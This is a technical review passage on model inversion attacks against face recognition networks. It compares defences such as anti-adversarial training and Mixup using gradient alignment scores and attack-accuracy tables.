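Deleting nearly all the pixels lowered attack accuracy by only 3 or 4 points. Formal bounds that assume the attacker's guesses are correct on average would imply unlimited protection for the deleted pixels. Torp and colleagues suggest that such bounds don't constrain the attack because its generator has already learned what faces look like and can fill in the missing pixels.

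Deleting 97.8% of the pixels removes less than 97.8% of the information about a face, however, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. About 1,100 pixels remain, as many as in a picture 33 pixels square. The model could still recognise 91% of test photographs, so the remaining pixels clearly held a lot of information about each person. The experiment shows that an attack can reveal a likeness without recovering the training pixels, but not that leakage is unrelated to information.

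### Robust and non-robust features

Torp and colleagues propose that leakage depends on the kind of features a model uses. A robust feature, such as the shape of a nose, still identifies the right person after small changes to the pixels. A non-robust feature also helps identify people in new photographs, but it is a faint pattern that people cannot see, and a tiny change to the image can reverse it. A model that relies on non-robust features can be accurate while giving an attacker little that looks like a face.

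To test this, they designed anti-adversarial training (AT-AT). Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to ignore misleading changes to a photograph. AT-AT teaches it to follow them:

1. Take a photograph x of person y and pick another person y′ at random.
2. Find a tiny change δ that makes the current model more likely to answer y′.
3. Train the model to answer y for the original photograph and y′ for the altered one.

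The objective combines both goals, with λ setting the weight of the second:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \min_\delta \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y')\right]$$

A person cannot tell x from x + δ, so the model can give different answers for them only by using patterns that people do not see. For ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, each pixel changed by at most 0.00015 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 1/26 of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

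The researchers trained ten networks and chose five at random to receive the extra term. Attack accuracy was 84% without it and 6.5% with it. Because they assigned the term at random, it must have caused the drop. The main AT-AT model still recognised 93.9% of test photographs, but it was extremely fragile. With changes of at most 0.00001 per pixel, its accuracy fell to 11.9%, while the undefended model's stayed at 96%.

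A model that recognises 93.9% of new photographs must hold a lot of information that distinguishes these people, so the low score does not mean that the information is gone. AT-AT stores more of it in a form that the attack cannot easily turn into a visible face.

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain why the form matters. The target model's gradient says how each pixel should change, but the attack can change only the latent code w. By the chain rule, the gradient for the code is

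$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = J^\top \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$$

where J records how each number in the code affects each pixel. Any part of the pixel gradient that the generator cannot reproduce drops out. An instruction to adjust the shape of the eyes survives, while one to add an invisible pattern mostly disappears. Peng and colleagues define an alignment score as the share of the gradient's length that survives when they project it onto the directions in which the generator can move. On ordinary models, this score stayed low throughout the attack even as confidence rose. Their hypothesis is that models with better-aligned gradients are easier to invert.

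Smith and colleagues measured the same score on their ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub, during the standard attack:

| Target model | Alignment score | Standard attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, weaker | 0.420 | 67.6% | 84.2% |
| Negative label smoothing | 0.216 | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| No defence | 0.144 | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| TL-DMI | 0.034 | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| AT-AT | 0.021 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
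| Trap-MID | 0.011 | 40.1% | 87.3% |

With negative label smoothing, the gradients are better aligned than on the undefended model, and images of them show the outlines of the eyes, nose and mouth. The standard attack fails despite these useful directions, which is good evidence that this defence misleads the attack. AT-AT has poorly aligned gradients and also resisted the adapted attacks, as expected from the theory. But Trap-MID has the lowest alignment score, and an adapted attack against it succeeded 87.3% of the time. The score covers only the path that one attack took, and an attack with a different objective can find a better path.

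These tests don't cover attackers who work without gradients. Such an attacker could submit many generated faces to the AT-AT model and keep those with the highest scores, or train an inversion network on the scores as Yang and colleagues did. If AT-AT works mainly by making the gradients useless, it may be less effective against these attacks.

The evidence on whether other defences work the same way as AT-AT is only correlational. Torp and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts attack accuracy from each model's accuracy on ordinary and slightly altered photographs. For 18 models that were undefended or used MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, the fit was almost perfect (0.952, where 1 is exact). But the formula has five fitted coefficients, which is a lot for 18 models. When Smith and colleagues applied it to 32 models with other defences or training methods, the fit fell to 0.317.

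They then refitted the formula to 16 models of the original kinds. On the other 32 models, the fit was 0.598 with the standard attack and evaluator, and 0.740 with the strongest attack and the robust evaluator. The typical error was still about 16 points. Robustness is therefore a rough warning sign of leakage that can be checked without running a particular inversion attack, but it cannot replace running one.

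### Two results for Mixup

Mixup, the training technique that blends pairs of photographs, is the hardest case to interpret because two studies published a month apart reached very different results. It blends the labels in the same proportion as the photographs:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

For each pair, training draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. A small α usually gives a λ near 0 or 1, so one photograph dominates. A larger α gives more even blends.

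Zhang and colleagues present Mixup as a defence that avoids overconfidence. Its average confidence about strangers was 0.27, below the undefended model's 0.42, and it had the lowest attack accuracy in seven of their eight comparisons. Blending the labels alone does not explain the low attack accuracy, because ordinary label smoothing also trains on softened labels, and its attack accuracy was 86.3%, about the same as with no defence.

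Smith and colleagues tested Mixup as a common training technique and found far less protection. Both studies used ResNet-152 models pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on FaceScrub. The table gives results without and with Mixup. The third row, calculated from α, shows how much the fainter photograph in each pair contributes on average.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
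| Publication | November 2026 | October 2026 |
| α | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Average share of the fainter photograph | 33% | 16% |
| Test accuracy | 96.4% → 94.6% | 94.3% → 97.1% |
| Standard attack | 85.9% → 10.9% | 82.3% → 48.8% |
| Strongest adapted attack | not tested | 96.9% → 90.6% |

The blending was about twice as strong in the November study, which probably explains much of the gap between 10.9% and 48.8%. Differences in training may also explain some of it. The two studies also disagree by 26 points on BiDO and by 30 on Trap-MID under the standard attack. Zhang and colleagues chose α on the set-up that gave the 10.9%. With the same α on three other combinations of data and architecture, attack accuracy was between 17% and 27%.

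With weaker blending, a better attack removed most of the protection, shrinking Mixup's advantage over the undefended model from 33.5 points to 6.3. On CelebA, the strongest attack similarly raised attack accuracy against Mixup from 25.6% to 66.8%, close to the undefended model's 69.5%. Even without adaptation, IF-GMI reached 76.1% on the FaceScrub model.

Nobody has yet run the adapted attacks on a model trained with α = 2.5. Zhang and colleagues used only the standard versions of Plug & Play and the later attack that adjusts its generator. They report that Mixup weakens the gradients and leaves the reconstructions further from the real photographs. Both are signs that the search stalled, and the adapted attacks might avoid this by taking larger steps.

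The robustness measurements also suggest that this model would leak more under a stronger attack. When an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.0005, the model still recognises 75.6% of photographs, close to the 78.9% for the model with weaker blending. The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to their strongest attacks predicts an attack accuracy of about 83% from the model's published accuracies. The formula's typical error on new kinds of models is about 20 points, so the prediction justifies running a stronger attack but can't replace it. For now, the 10.9% shows that strong blending defeats the standard attack, but not that the model has stored less about the people in its training data.
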